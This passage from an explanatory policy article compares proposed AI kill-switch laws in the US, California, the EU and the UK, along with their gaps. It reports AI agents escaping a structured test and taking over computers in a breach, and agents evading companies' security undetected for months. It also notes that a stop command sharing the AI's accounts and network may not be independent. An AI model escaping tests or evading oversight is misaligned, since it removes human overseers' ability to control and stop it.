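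The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Penalties can reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the emergency rules.

Even the higher penalty may not persuade a large company to switch off its AI. An AI that earns more than $7.3 billion a year brings in over $20 million a day, so a shutdown could cost its owner more in lost revenue than the fine. The government could also sue, which might matter more. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), the law would still rely on private companies' cooperation, since officials would have no switch of their own.

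The emergency power would also come too late for some failures. Under the decision rule, a 1% chance of a failure can justify a shutdown, but the Secretary must first determine that an incident has happened. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. A report 15 days later would have reached the government on August 4, six days after the company shut down the last version it found.

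The bill might not have applied to that incident. It exempts red-teaming and "other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a structured test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped counting as red-teaming when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the exemption for "other structured testing" might still apply, since the bill does not define that term.

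The text requires a capability but does not address independence. A company could meet the requirement with a stop command that runs through the same accounts and network as the AI. The Secretary might be able to demand more when writing the detailed rules, but the bill does not list independence among the things the Secretary must consider. The bill also does not expressly require companies to test the capability before they need it.

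### Other bills and laws

| Measure | Who could order a stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | People using a mechanism that the developer installs | One senator blocked it in September, and a House member introduced a bill of the same name a week later |
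| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | People who control an agent's access | Introduced in September but not passed |
| California's recommendations | The company, or the state in an emergency | Not law |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | The person overseeing the AI | Law, but probably not yet binding on most systems |
| UK proposals | Not settled | The government rejected them in September |

Republican senator John Kennedy tried to pass the Senate's AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported the attempt on September 17). Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. He argued that Congress could kill innovation by rushing to act before anyone understood the technology (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının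 oylanması talebi engellendi*). Tom Kean Jr, who introduced the House bill on September 24, argued that humans must stay in control of complex AI systems (quoted in McEachran, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST, a federal standards agency, write guidelines for tracking AI agents, identifying who built them and revoking their access. The bill concentrates on detection because, its sponsors say, organisations can't easily stop agents they can't see.

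Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also prefers compulsory monitoring to a shutdown mechanism. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Giella (2026) quotes his view that AIs don't yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". The July agents did take over computers, though OpenAI was able to stop them. Monitoring also does little good if nobody can act on the results.

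Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it doesn't, the bill's chances next year are hard to judge. Democrats will control both houses and Lieu will be part of their House leadership, but President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if they won.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to shut it down fully and promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because it covered only the most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. Kuang (2026) describes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* how Newsom revived the idea two years later.

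California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, asked officials whether a kill switch for the most advanced models was feasible and would work. Its stated reasons were that AI agents had defeated companies' security measures, sometimes undetected for months, and that the federal government had failed to act. An independent organisation would keep checking that the switch worked. None of the US bills described here includes such a check. To establish that a switch is independent, an outside test would have to look for shared accounts and networks.

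The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on November 18. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Congress could still limit what California does. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, would stop states from adding new audit and incident-reporting requirements, but one of its sponsors now proposes to let stricter state laws stand.

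Article 14 of the EU AI Act aims to reduce the risks that "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or in critical infrastructure, pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar and bring it to a safe state. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give that person the necessary training and authority, so the overseer may decide when to stop it. But the button can be part of the AI's own software, so Article 14 doesn't require independence either. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products, and the EU appears to have agreed.

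The UK government has refused to require a kill switch. The reason quoted in the headline of *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) is that Britain would still be at the mercy of superintelligent AIs created in the United States. This is a fair objection to relying on a British switch for protection against an AI running in America, but a weaker reason for leaving British hospitals or power companies without an independent way to stop the AI they run themselves.
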